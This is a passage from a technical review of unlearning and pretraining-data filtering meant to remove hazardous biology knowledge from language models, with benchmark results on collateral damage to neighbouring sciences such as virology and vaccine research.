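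Hazardous and benign knowledge are probably hard to separate in scientific writing. A paper on influenza may explain in one paragraph how the virus changes and what this means for a vaccine, and later papers repeat its findings in other words. A developer can separate such material before training but cannot change what a finished model was trained on. However, the experiments used fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining has the same effect.

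### What a good pair of sets needs

The forget set and retain set should differ in hazard and in as little else as possible. If the forget set has a passage on how viruses escape immunity, the retain set needs a benign one of similar style and length on the same subject, such as an explanation of why last year's influenza vaccine protects less well. The retain set also needs ordinary text on many other subjects, because the method has to preserve everything else the model knows. The forget set should express each piece of knowledge in several ways, since a model that fails to answer one question may still answer a rephrased version. Developers need separate test examples to tell whether the model has learned the boundary or only the training examples.

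Labelling errors do the most harm close to the boundary between hazardous and benign knowledge. A hazardous passage in the retain set protects knowledge the developer wants to remove, almost completely if the retain weight is as high as 1200. A benign passage in the forget set makes the model lose useful science unless similar passages in the retain set protect it.

Mixed documents cause both problems because a single label covers both hazardous and benign text. RMU's forget loss averages over every token. If the developer puts an entire 6,000-token article with 200 hazardous tokens in the forget set, about 97% of the tokens that RMU disrupts are benign. If the article goes in the retain set, RMU protects the hazardous passage along with the rest. Splitting articles into passages reduces the mixing but gives the developer many more labels to get right.

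## What gets lost in neighbouring sciences

Flaws in the forget and retain sets leave gaps in the finished model's knowledge. Li and colleagues reported the first detailed figures in 2024. They used RMU, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models, and gave scores for all of MMLU and for four subjects close to the removed fields.

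| Test | Zephyr-7B, before → after (%) | Yi-34B, before → after (%) | Mixtral-8x7B, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
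| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

On Zephyr-7B, the WMDP biology score halved, while the overall MMLU score fell by one point. College biology fell by 4.9 points, or about 7 of its 144 questions, which could be partly chance. Introductory virology fell almost to the guessing level of 25%, and computer security lost half of its margin above guessing. Yi-34B, a larger model, lost even more in both subjects, while Mixtral's virology score stayed slightly above guessing.

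The overall score hides this because a 30-point fall in one of 57 equally weighted subjects lowers the average by only about half a point. Some papers, such as *ICCU* (2026), instead pool MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, which gives small subjects even less weight. On Zephyr-7B, the losses in virology (166 questions) and computer security (100) come to about 64 questions. That would lower a pooled score by 0.46 points, so two subjects with under 2% of the questions would account for almost half of the one-point drop. Someone who sees only the overall score cannot tell large losses in a few subjects from a slight loss in all of them.

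Unlearning can also damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects outside biology. In separate experiments, Li and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn economics and law, using textbooks as the forget sets. Unlearning economics lowered its econometrics score by 4.4 points. Unlearning law lowered its score in jurisprudence, which it was supposed to retain, by 34.3 points, more than the 28.9-point drop in law itself.

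The damage also depends on the method and on how much it removes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports subject scores for six methods. Three of them removed little, leaving WMDP biology at about 70%, and scored 53–54% in virology and 79–82% in computer security. RMU lowered WMDP biology to 33% and still scored 49% in virology, a much smaller loss than on Zephyr-7B, but only 58% in computer security. Adaptive-RMU, a variant, lowered WMDP biology by another 6 points, to 27%, and scored 31% in virology and 32% in computer security. NPO kept virology at 54% but left WMDP biology at 53%. A method can do less damage simply because it removes less, so comparisons of damage are fair only between methods that remove a similar amount.

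### How damage changes with distance

Unlearning tends to do the most damage to knowledge closest to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after unlearning and found larger changes on retained examples that the model represents similarly to the forget set.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) traced this effect across biology in *RippleBench*. They started from the 584 topics behind WMDP's biology questions and ranked the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles to each. A language model then wrote 352,961 questions about these articles. For the influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include other kinds of influenza. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia are within the first 50, and herd immunity ranks between 250 and 500. Articles beyond 500 are essentially unrelated.

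All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B hurt performance most near the removed topics, and with nearly all of them performance recovered on more distant topics. The recovery was smooth with ELM, which trains a model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject. With GradDiff and TAR, performance stayed well below the original model's even on distant topics. ELM produced almost the same curve on four models, which suggests the pattern depends more on the method than on the model.

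The models also did much better on the closest Wikipedia questions than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. Another possible explanation is that the Wikipedia questions test more basic facts. If their conclusion is right, much of the knowledge near the target survives unlearning, which helps the vaccine team but is a problem for the developer, because some of that knowledge is hazardous too. The benchmark measures distance from a topic without separating harmless questions from harmful ones, so it can't measure how much of the loss near the target was unintended.

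### Gaps that standard benchmarks miss

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could no longer answer well after unlearning. They call such a gap a *knowledge hole* if the forget set does not contain the answer.

To test the unlearning method RMU, researchers took 200 papers from the WMDP biology forget set, extracted five keywords from each and had a language model write a harmless question about every keyword. They kept 105 questions after removing unsuitable ones. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B's average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5 after unlearning, and 46% of its answers received the lowest grade, typically because they were incomplete or gibberish. Its MMLU score in the same study fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

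Ko and colleagues then trained a model to write new questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly. They selected 75 varied questions from the worst failures. The original model averaged 7.7 on these, while the unlearned model averaged 1.0 and received the lowest grade on 98.7% of them. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine, the unlearned model produced a meaningless string of words.

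The search kept only questions that had already produced a failure, so the 98.7% does not estimate how often ordinary users would see one. The search is more useful for showing where failures occur. RMU's failures clustered around viral disease, vaccines, diagnosis and treatment. The researchers used three other methods to remove harmful answers about drugs and weapons, and the failures from those methods spread to cooking, folklore and everyday advice. One of the resulting models could no longer answer a question about how to tell whether a mushroom is edible.

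The result for the 105 keyword questions may understate the damage. The filter discarded almost 900 of the original 1,000 questions, probably because the forget papers cover so much ordinary science that they contain many of the answers. The definition of a knowledge hole excludes those questions, but a vaccine researcher would still need that knowledge.

Attempts to repair the gaps had limited success. Ko and colleagues used LLMU, a method that worsens a model's predictions on the forget set and trains it to give irrelevant answers. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on the questions it had failed raised its average score on keyword questions from 3.5 to over 7, but harmful answers returned on 10% or 90% of the forget set, depending on the training objective. The researchers also added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again, repeating this process three times. Harmful answers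 stayed at zero, but each new search found many failures. This does not show that the number of gaps stayed the same, because a search designed to find failures will usually find some.

These measurements also vary between runs. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random starting points, the average grade on the keyword questions was 5.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a single run could make the method look either fairly safe or very damaging.

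*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to models that also process images. Its definition of a knowledge hole includes failures that arise from a harmless picture and a harmless question together.

Damage can also depend on the text around a question. Ling and colleagues showed this in a single case with their plant pigment example, and also measured it across MMLU. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 56.5% when it saw the questions alone, but 29.5% when a WMDP question came first. The original model scored 55.9% with the same addition, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. In a milder test, which put a short cue related to hazardous biology before each question, the gap was much smaller, with the original model at 53.1% and the RMU version at 50.2%. Virologists' ordinary work uses many of the terms in the forget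 set, so their results probably fall between those of the two tests. The usual MMLU test has no such terms near its questions, so it measures the model under the most favourable conditions.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

Developers normally discover the damage only after changing the model. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict it from the data alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately. They measured damage by *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text.

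Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the forget set badly. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity to 5.2 times its original level on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on passages about different topics. Two other methods, NPO and UNDIAL, caused much smaller increases, but with every method and on both models tested, perplexity rose most on the forgotten passages and least on different topics.

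Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean that a model has lost facts, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and used them to test Llama after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on others about the same topic and 2.9 points on those about other topics. The intended loss was itself small, as the model still answered 52% of the questions about the forgotten passages correctly.

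To predict how much damage would spread from the forget set to the test set, the researchers described each pair of sets with 80 features, such as text length, vocabulary and similarity in meaning. They trained simple statistical models on these features and tested them on topics left out of the training. The best single predictor was the distance between the average meaning of the two sets, with more damage when the sets were closer.

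It is unclear how well the predictions work. The paper reports rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, where 1 means a perfect ordering. But another of its comparisons, on Llama alone, gives 0.54 and 0.59 for the same two methods. Even with the lower correlations, the predictions could help a developer decide which of several forget sets to examine first.

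It is less clear that the approach would help with hazardous biology. The ten Wikipedia topics were well separated, whereas any forget set on dangerous virology lies close to vaccine research. The developer already knows the risk there is high and needs to know which of two similar forget sets would do less harm. Su and colleagues did not test that comparison or RMU.

### Weaknesses of multiple-choice tests

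Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which can hide damage. Li and colleagues, for example, took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability, which yields an answer even if the model would write gibberish if asked to explain itself. A model may also recognise a correct statement that it could no longer produce.

Some questions can also be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on WMDP biology by always choosing the longest option, while random guessing would score about 25%. Zephyr-7B's original score of 63.7% corresponds to knowing about 52% of the answers if the floor is 25%, but only about 33% if it is 46%. A model that had lost all its knowledge of harmless virology could still score 46% on a test with the same flaw. To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues prepared a subset of the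 questions that resists such shortcuts and another in cloze format, in which the model completes a statement without seeing a list of options.

The shortcut also makes very low scores harder to interpret. A model that had lost only its biology knowledge could still pick the longest answer, yet Zephyr-7B scored only 31.2% after RMU. It may have lost the ability to process the questions as well as the knowledge to answer them.

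RippleBench has a similar weakness, because C is the correct answer to 44% of its questions and A to only 10%. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the original and unlearned models face the same questions, so the imbalance should cancel out. It might not if unlearning changes which letter a model favours. A damaged model with no knowledge left would score 44% if it always answered C but 10% if it always answered A.

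Some of MMLU's virology questions may also be unclear or have the wrong answer marked as correct. GPT-4 scored 93.9% in college biology but only 58.2% in virology, which is odd for introductory material. Faulty questions would leave even a good model's score little room to fall before it reached the guessing level, so partial losses of knowledge would be hard to see.

WMDP scores can also fall because of collateral damage. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget sets for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The search was crude and many of the matches were coincidences, but it suggests that much of the fall in cybersecurity scores comes from unlearning that spreads beyond the text in the forget set. This spread could also explain why models lose ordinary computer security knowledge.

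The most serious gap in these tests is research-level science. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and RippleBench relies on Wikipedia. WMDP tests expert knowledge but treats all of it as knowledge to remove. The influenza vaccine team needs harmless expert knowledge, such as how to interpret antibody measurements against this year's strains. A model could lose this knowledge without any of these tests clearly showing the loss.

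### What a convincing measurement would contain

Specialists would need to write research-level questions in fields neighbouring the target and agree on which ones are harmless before anyone tests a model. The model should answer in its own words, and graders should not know whether an answer came from the original or the changed version. Some questions should include the technical vocabulary and background that a scientist would normally supply, since Ling and colleagues found that context can matter more than the question.

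Each field needs its own score and enough questions to make that score reliable. With 166 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is almost 8 percentage points, and it takes about 1,000 questions to reduce it to 3. Researchers should also repeat the unlearning several times and compare methods at the same level of forgetting.

The hardest part is deciding how much loss to expect from a clean removal. A model that had never seen the forget set would also know a little less about nearby subjects, because the papers in that set contain some ordinary science. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), which studies image classifiers, therefore compares each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, and counts only the additional loss as collateral damage. Retraining a large language model for every test would cost too much, but O'Brien and colleagues have released models trained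 with and without dual-use biology. Ling and colleagues have used this pair as a reference for 3,000 harmless questions that each followed a WMDP question. The same comparison on research-level virology would show how much of the damage comes from the unlearning method and how much would result from removing those papers by any method.

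## Shared structure inside the network

A network stores many facts in the same weights, so removing one fact changes its answers about others. For small adjustments, basic calculus gives the size of the change.

### How one step changes two losses

A model's loss on a set of texts is high when it predicts them badly. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Let g_f be the gradient for the forget set and g_r the gradient for the retain set. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, moves the weights by η · g_f, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation, the two losses then change by

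change in forget loss ≈ η · (g_f · g_f)

change in retain loss ≈ η · (g_f · g_r)

The dot in brackets is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The retain loss rises along with the forget loss if the gradients point in similar directions, and stays the same if they are at right angles.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with g_f = (3, 1) and g_r = (1, 2). In units of η, the full step raises the forget loss by 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 and the retain loss by 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. To avoid raising the retain loss, the algorithm can subtract the part of g_f that lies along g_r, which is (1, 2), leaving a step of (2, −1). This step leaves the retain loss unchanged (2×1 − 1×2 = 0) but raises the forget loss by only 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, half as much as the full step.

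In general, the harmless share is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

| Angle between gradients | Cosine | Harmless share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 75% |
| 45° (the example) | 0.71 | 50% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 25% |
| 10° | 0.98 | 3% |
| 0° | 1 | 0% |

The corrected step is also shorter than the original. Stretching it to the original length would raise the forget loss by 7.1 instead of 5, but this increase also shrinks to zero as the gradients align. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no small step of the same length can raise the forget loss more without also raising the retain loss. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds the same conflict within individual weight matrices, where improving one objective worsens the other along any direction in which the two strongly conflict.

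Chen and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier by making the images to be forgotten increasingly similar to the ones to be kept. The dot product rose almost exactly in line with the similarity, and every unlearning method they tried became less effective. On Llama-2-7B, adding paraphrases of the forget text to the retain set raised the average dot product by about half. Their own method checks the dot product before each step and stops when it can no longer make the required progress without harming the retain set.

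### Where the small-step picture fails

The formula treats each loss as a straight line, but real losses curve. Chen and colleagues estimate that curvature changes a step's effect on its own training data by less than 1% at their learning rate. Curvature matters more for the retain set. After the correction in the example, the predicted change in the retain loss is zero, so any actual change comes from curvature. A well-trained model also has a retain gradient close to zero, because training has already reduced that loss. The formula therefore predicts almost no damage on average, even when the step does cause damage.

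*Forgetting Has Neighbors* analyses unlearning in linear regression, where the effects can be worked out exactly. After gradient ascent on one deleted example, the expected extra loss on a retained example grows with the square of the overlap between the two. A retained example with an overlap of 0.9 therefore has nine times the expected extra loss of one with an overlap of 0.3, which may help explain why damage concentrates near the removed topic. The paper also analyses unlearning with random labels, after which further training on the retain set can repair the model's answers on that set but leave errors on other examples near the deleted ones.

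The average retain loss can also hide damage to individual facts. The retain gradient (1, 2) could be the average of two facts' gradients, (2, 1) and (0, 3). The corrected step (2, −1) leaves their average loss unchanged, but raises the first fact's loss by 3 and lowers the second's by 3. *What Should LLMs Forget* tries to limit this damage by training more often on the retain examples closest to the forget set.

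The gradients change as unlearning proceeds. Chen and colleagues found that the overlap grew with each round, leaving fewer harmless directions. Gradient ascent can also become unstable because the usual loss has no upper limit. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can then grow without bound, and when they do, the steps are no longer small.

Unlearning can also damage other knowledge more when the forget set includes facts the model never learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about fictional authors and then applied gradient ascent. The probability the model gave to correct answers about other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.658 when the forget set contained only facts it had learned, and to 0.412 when the set also contained facts it had never seen. The model had no specific memory of the unfamiliar facts to remove,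 and their gradients overlapped much more with the retain gradient. Forget sets made from specialist papers probably contain many facts that a model never learned, so some of the damage they cause may bring no benefit.

Finally, a loss does not fully describe what a model does. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) brought several unlearned digit classifiers to the same forget loss and found that their outputs differed widely. They propose another measure of entanglement, *retain cross-leverage*, which estimates how much changes aimed at the forget set affect outputs on the retain set. It accounts for curvature by giving more weight to directions that the retain data constrain only loosely.

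### Why forgetting Paris affects Madrid

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this overlap between single facts in Llama-3.2-1B. The weight updates for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine similarity of 0.84, which predicts that unlearning the Paris fact would weaken the Madrid fact 84% as strongly. This figure does not measure lost answers. By the formula above, an update that avoided the Madrid direction would keep only about 29% of its progress on unlearning the Paris fact, and it would need to protect other facts too.

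The overlap depended heavily on wording. The same fact about Paris had a similarity of 54% in German but only 4% in Portuguese, far less than a different fact in English. Kim and colleagues also found that unlearning some facts about one of their fictional authors weakened that author's other facts hardly more than it weakened facts about unrelated people. A network's shared structure therefore need not follow the way people group knowledge, which makes it hard to choose the right retain examples by topic.

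To see where the overlap comes from, consider one weight matrix and one token. The update is the product of two lists of numbers: the activation a entering the matrix, and the gradient b coming back from its output. The overlap between the updates for two facts is then

(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

The updates for two facts don't overlap if either their activations or their gradients are at right angles. Sondej and Yang found that activations were very similar across different facts, and gradients somewhat less so. Most of each activation and gradient vector encoded general features, such as what kind of answer is likely to come next.

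CIR removes these general features before it calculates the update:

1. The model processes the forget set, and CIR records the activations and gradients at each of the layers it will change.
2. CIR finds their average and the main directions in which they vary, using principal component analysis.
3. It subtracts the parts of each activation and gradient that lie along these common directions (24 for activations and 36 for gradients).
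4. It calculates the weight update from what is left, and finds the common directions again after each pass through the data.

For example, suppose the activations for France and Spain are (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.96. If the first entry is the common direction, removing it leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with facts from 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They stopped unlearning with CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the two older methods a rise of 3% because at 0.1% neither lowered accuracy by more than a point. They then fine-tuned each model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the remaining 20%. After this attack, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios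 are so large partly because the older methods had lost almost all of their effect.

A comparison from the search for good settings isolates CIR's contribution more clearly. With the same layers, unlearning loss and limit on damage, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack was 57.2% without CIR and 43.7% with it. Changing the loss as well lowered accuracy to 37.4%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

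In 50 further runs, the attack reversed most of the forgetting that happened after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but not the forgetting before that point. Sondej and Yang suggest that fine-tuning on other biology repairs the general features that careless unlearning breaks, and that the hazardous facts return with them. If so, a more selective method would also be more robust, at least against someone who trains on related facts. The attack did not train on the tested facts themselves, so it provides little evidence of how well the unlearning would resist someone who has the missing text.

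The damage limit was based on Wikipedia text, where a loss in virology would barely show up. CIR also assumes that whatever is common across the forget set is harmless. This assumption works for removing specific facts, but it would leave general abilities such as planning experiments in place, and these matter most according to the broad-competence position.

### Staying clear of benign directions

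*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* also removes shared directions, but takes them from its benign calibration questions. It finds the main directions among the activations h that these questions send into a layer, and keeps enough of them to account for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length, usually 95%. Together they form the *benign subspace*. If the columns of V are these directions, the matrix

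P = I − V · Vᵀ

removes the part of an activation that lies in the subspace. The changed layer then computes W · h + ΔW · P · h, where W is the old weight matrix and ΔW the update. An activation entirely inside the benign subspace gives P · h = 0, so no update can alter the layer's response to it. With the 95% setting, about 5% of the squared length of the benign activations remains exposed.

In the layers that the method changes, the benign subspace took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. That figure is little help in locating the hazardous knowledge, most of which could lie in the same 8%. If it does, the method must either leave that knowledge in place or damage the benign knowledge.

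The results of a version that edits the weights in a single calculation, without training, suggest such a conflict. They come from Gemma-3-4B:

| Share of benign activations protected | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| 90% | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| 95% | 39.1 | 54.6 |
| 99% | 40.1 | 56.5 |

More protection of benign directions preserved hazardous knowledge along with general knowledge. That protection does not fully explain why the version that uses training left Qwen3.5-4B with nearly all its hazardous knowledge, because a comparison without any protection lowered the WMDP score only from 49.4% to 47.3%. Part of the reason may be that the method changes only the last quarter of the network's attention layers. The model's higher refusal rate seems to depend on refusals it had already learned, since SmolLM3-3B almost never refused hazardous requests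 before or after unlearning.

The protected Qwen models did not regain hazardous knowledge during 100 steps of fine-tuning, whereas within 30 steps the unprotected one had regained half of what it had lost. But the protected models had lost only about one point, so they had little to regain.

### Changing the network while keeping the data

None of these experiments isolates the network's own contribution to the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt aimed to do so in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were the adjacent domain, and nearly everything else was the retain set.

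The models differed in how much of their training used Selective Gradient Masking, a technique that directs what a model learns about biology into a small set of weights. One model was trained without it, one with it throughout, and the rest with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training.

To check that this had separated biology from other subjects, Wybitul and colleagues took the final-layer activations for a sample of articles and averaged them into one point per article. They then compared the clouds of points for different subjects using three measures:

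- The *Variance Entanglement Score* compares the spread within each cloud to the distance between them. A lower score means better separation.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the averages of the two clouds after a mathematical transformation that also captures differences in shape.
- *Sliced Wasserstein distance* estimates how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over many random directions.

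On all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the technique's share of training grew, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. The retain and adjacent subjects also drifted apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

The researchers then unlearned biology from every model with RMU and two other methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) most strongly emphasizes the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) pushes the model's weights away from their original values while training on the retain set. The researchers compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes perplexity about one and a half times its original level.

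| Method | Retain cost in the least separated model, relative to the most separated | Adjacent domain |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| WDR | about 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

This is the most direct evidence that entanglement in the network contributes to collateral damage. It is weakest in the adjacent domain, where developers most need it, because only WGA showed a clear benefit there. RMU did so little damage in every model that any differences there may have been too small to detect. The model with 20% masking was also an exception under RMU, because it did about as well as the most separated models.

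Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may also have altered other properties of the models. The models were tiny by current standards, and the forget set covered all of biology. Separating hazardous virology from vaccine research would require a much finer division, and nobody has shown that a network can learn one.

### Which connected facts survive

These experiments concern entanglement between knowledge to be removed and knowledge to be kept. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026) studied connections among the facts to be removed. They built one network of people, places and things that appear together in the Harry Potter books, and another from Wikipedia articles on US senators. They counted a question as more entangled if it mentioned names closely linked to the central figures. They then tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion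 parameters.

Before unlearning, the models answered entangled questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with WHP ("Who's Harry Potter"), which trains a model to give generic answers in place of the real ones, entangled facts were still the most likely to survive, but the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After unlearning with the other method, which combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing answers on the retain set, entangled facts were the *least* likely to survive, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25, and this pattern held for every model on both subjects.

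Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. A well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent on any of them also weakens it. WHP mostly changes the answers and leaves the connections in place. If this explanation is right, developers using a method like WHP should check the best-connected facts most carefully. With gradient ascent, isolated facts are more likely to remain.

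To test whether connections cause these differences, the researchers reworded questions to mention more or fewer linked names. Mentioning more names raised accuracy under WHP from 11% to 69% but lowered it under gradient ascent from 13% to 4%. Mentioning fewer names had the opposite effects. However, an extra name can give the model a clue to the answer, so the rewording changed more than the entanglement score. Clues alone would not easily explain why the same change lowered accuracy under gradient ascent.

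## Filtering the training data

A developer can keep hazardous text out of the training data rather than try to separate hazardous from benign knowledge in a network's shared weights. The model then has less hazardous knowledge mixed in with the rest. But the developer has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, and any mistake will leave in hazardous text or remove useful science.

### Two kinds of error

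*Recall* and *precision* measure how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A filter that removes everything has perfect recall and very poor precision. Most filters score each document and remove those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but usually discards more benign text too.

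O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models without dual-use biology, tested a keyword filter on a labelled test set and found a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%. For every 1,000 documents the filter removed, about 440 were hazardous and 560 were benign, and it missed about 8 hazardous ones. The researchers chose this balance because they wanted to miss as few hazardous documents as possible.

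The 44% is probably too high for ordinary web text, because over a third of the documents in the test set were hazardous. The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword filter had flagged. It labeled only 11% of them hazardous, even though they had instructed it to count borderline pages as hazardous. By that measure, about 89% of the web pages removed were benign.

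### A keyword list and a classifier

To make the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama extract technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set and check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of them. A random sample from the list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics", so the filter could flag almost anything the influenza vaccine team publishes.

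The *strong filter* uses only the keyword list. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. If the 75,000 labelled pages are typical, roughly 30 million of the removed documents were benign. The filter also removed 9.36% of the documents from a shorter final stage of training, which used more scientific text.

A less strict version of the filter adds a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which reviews the documents that the keyword list flags and restores those that look harmless. Using the classifier in the final stage of training reduced the share of data removed from that stage to 4.96%. Even when the classifier reviewed both stages, building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

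The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, each on the same amount of text. They measured hazardous knowledge with their two stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions, the shortcut-resistant multiple-choice set and the completion (cloze) test.

| Filter | WMDP, multiple choice (%) | WMDP, completion (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
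|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the final stage only | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

All three filters brought the completion score close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the general scores hardly changed. Nearly all the gain in the table's highest average comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. That gain is probably due more to chance than to any benefit from filtering.

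A filter can discard so much benign text with so little loss of general knowledge because that knowledge appears in many documents, and the model can learn it from the ones that remain. Losses are most likely in specialist knowledge close to the target, which has fewer other sources. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology using MMLU's high-school and college questions, and they report only minor effects on general abilities. But that biology score excludes medical genetics and virology, so it doesn't measure how much vaccine science the filtered models lost.

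The filter appears to have removed some useful medical information. The researchers printed random examples of documents it removed even after the classifier had reviewed them. These include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients. Others were clearly removed by mistake, such as a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code. A model loses little by missing the basketball article, but medical papers contain details that may appear nowhere else.

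A more precise filter might avoid much of this. With a higher classifier threshold, the same pipeline removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained this way but did not include it in their main tests, so it is unclear how much hazardous knowledge the model learned.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader filter that Anthropic built for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU and having a version without refusals answer questions from WMDP. They used these answers to compare several classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and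 equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, when it judged documents against a written set of rules. Running it on the whole training collection would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

As a compromise, the researchers had the small model flag documents and the large one check them, but models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones they had used to compare classifiers. They settled on the small classifier alone. A high F1 score on artificial text did not predict success, which is a reason to judge a filter by the models it produces.

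With the chosen filter, a medium-sized model scored 30.8% on the WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction, which is correct if measured from the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. With the correction for guessing used earlier, the scores correspond to knowledge of about 12% of the answers for the unfiltered model and about 8% for the filtered one, so two-thirds of a small amount of knowledge remained. On the same scale, the strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study removed about 42% of the above-chance score on their multiple-choice questions, although the models and questions differ.

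At this threshold, the filter caused no significant drop on any harmless test, including MMLU, computer code and the chemistry and biology questions. When Chen and colleagues made the filter more aggressive, scores fell most in chemistry and biology, consistent with the damage to neighbouring sciences seen after unlearning. The result is an encouraging sign that filtering can be selective, but the model had little hazardous knowledge to separate, so a more capable model would be a harder test.

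### Removing words instead of documents

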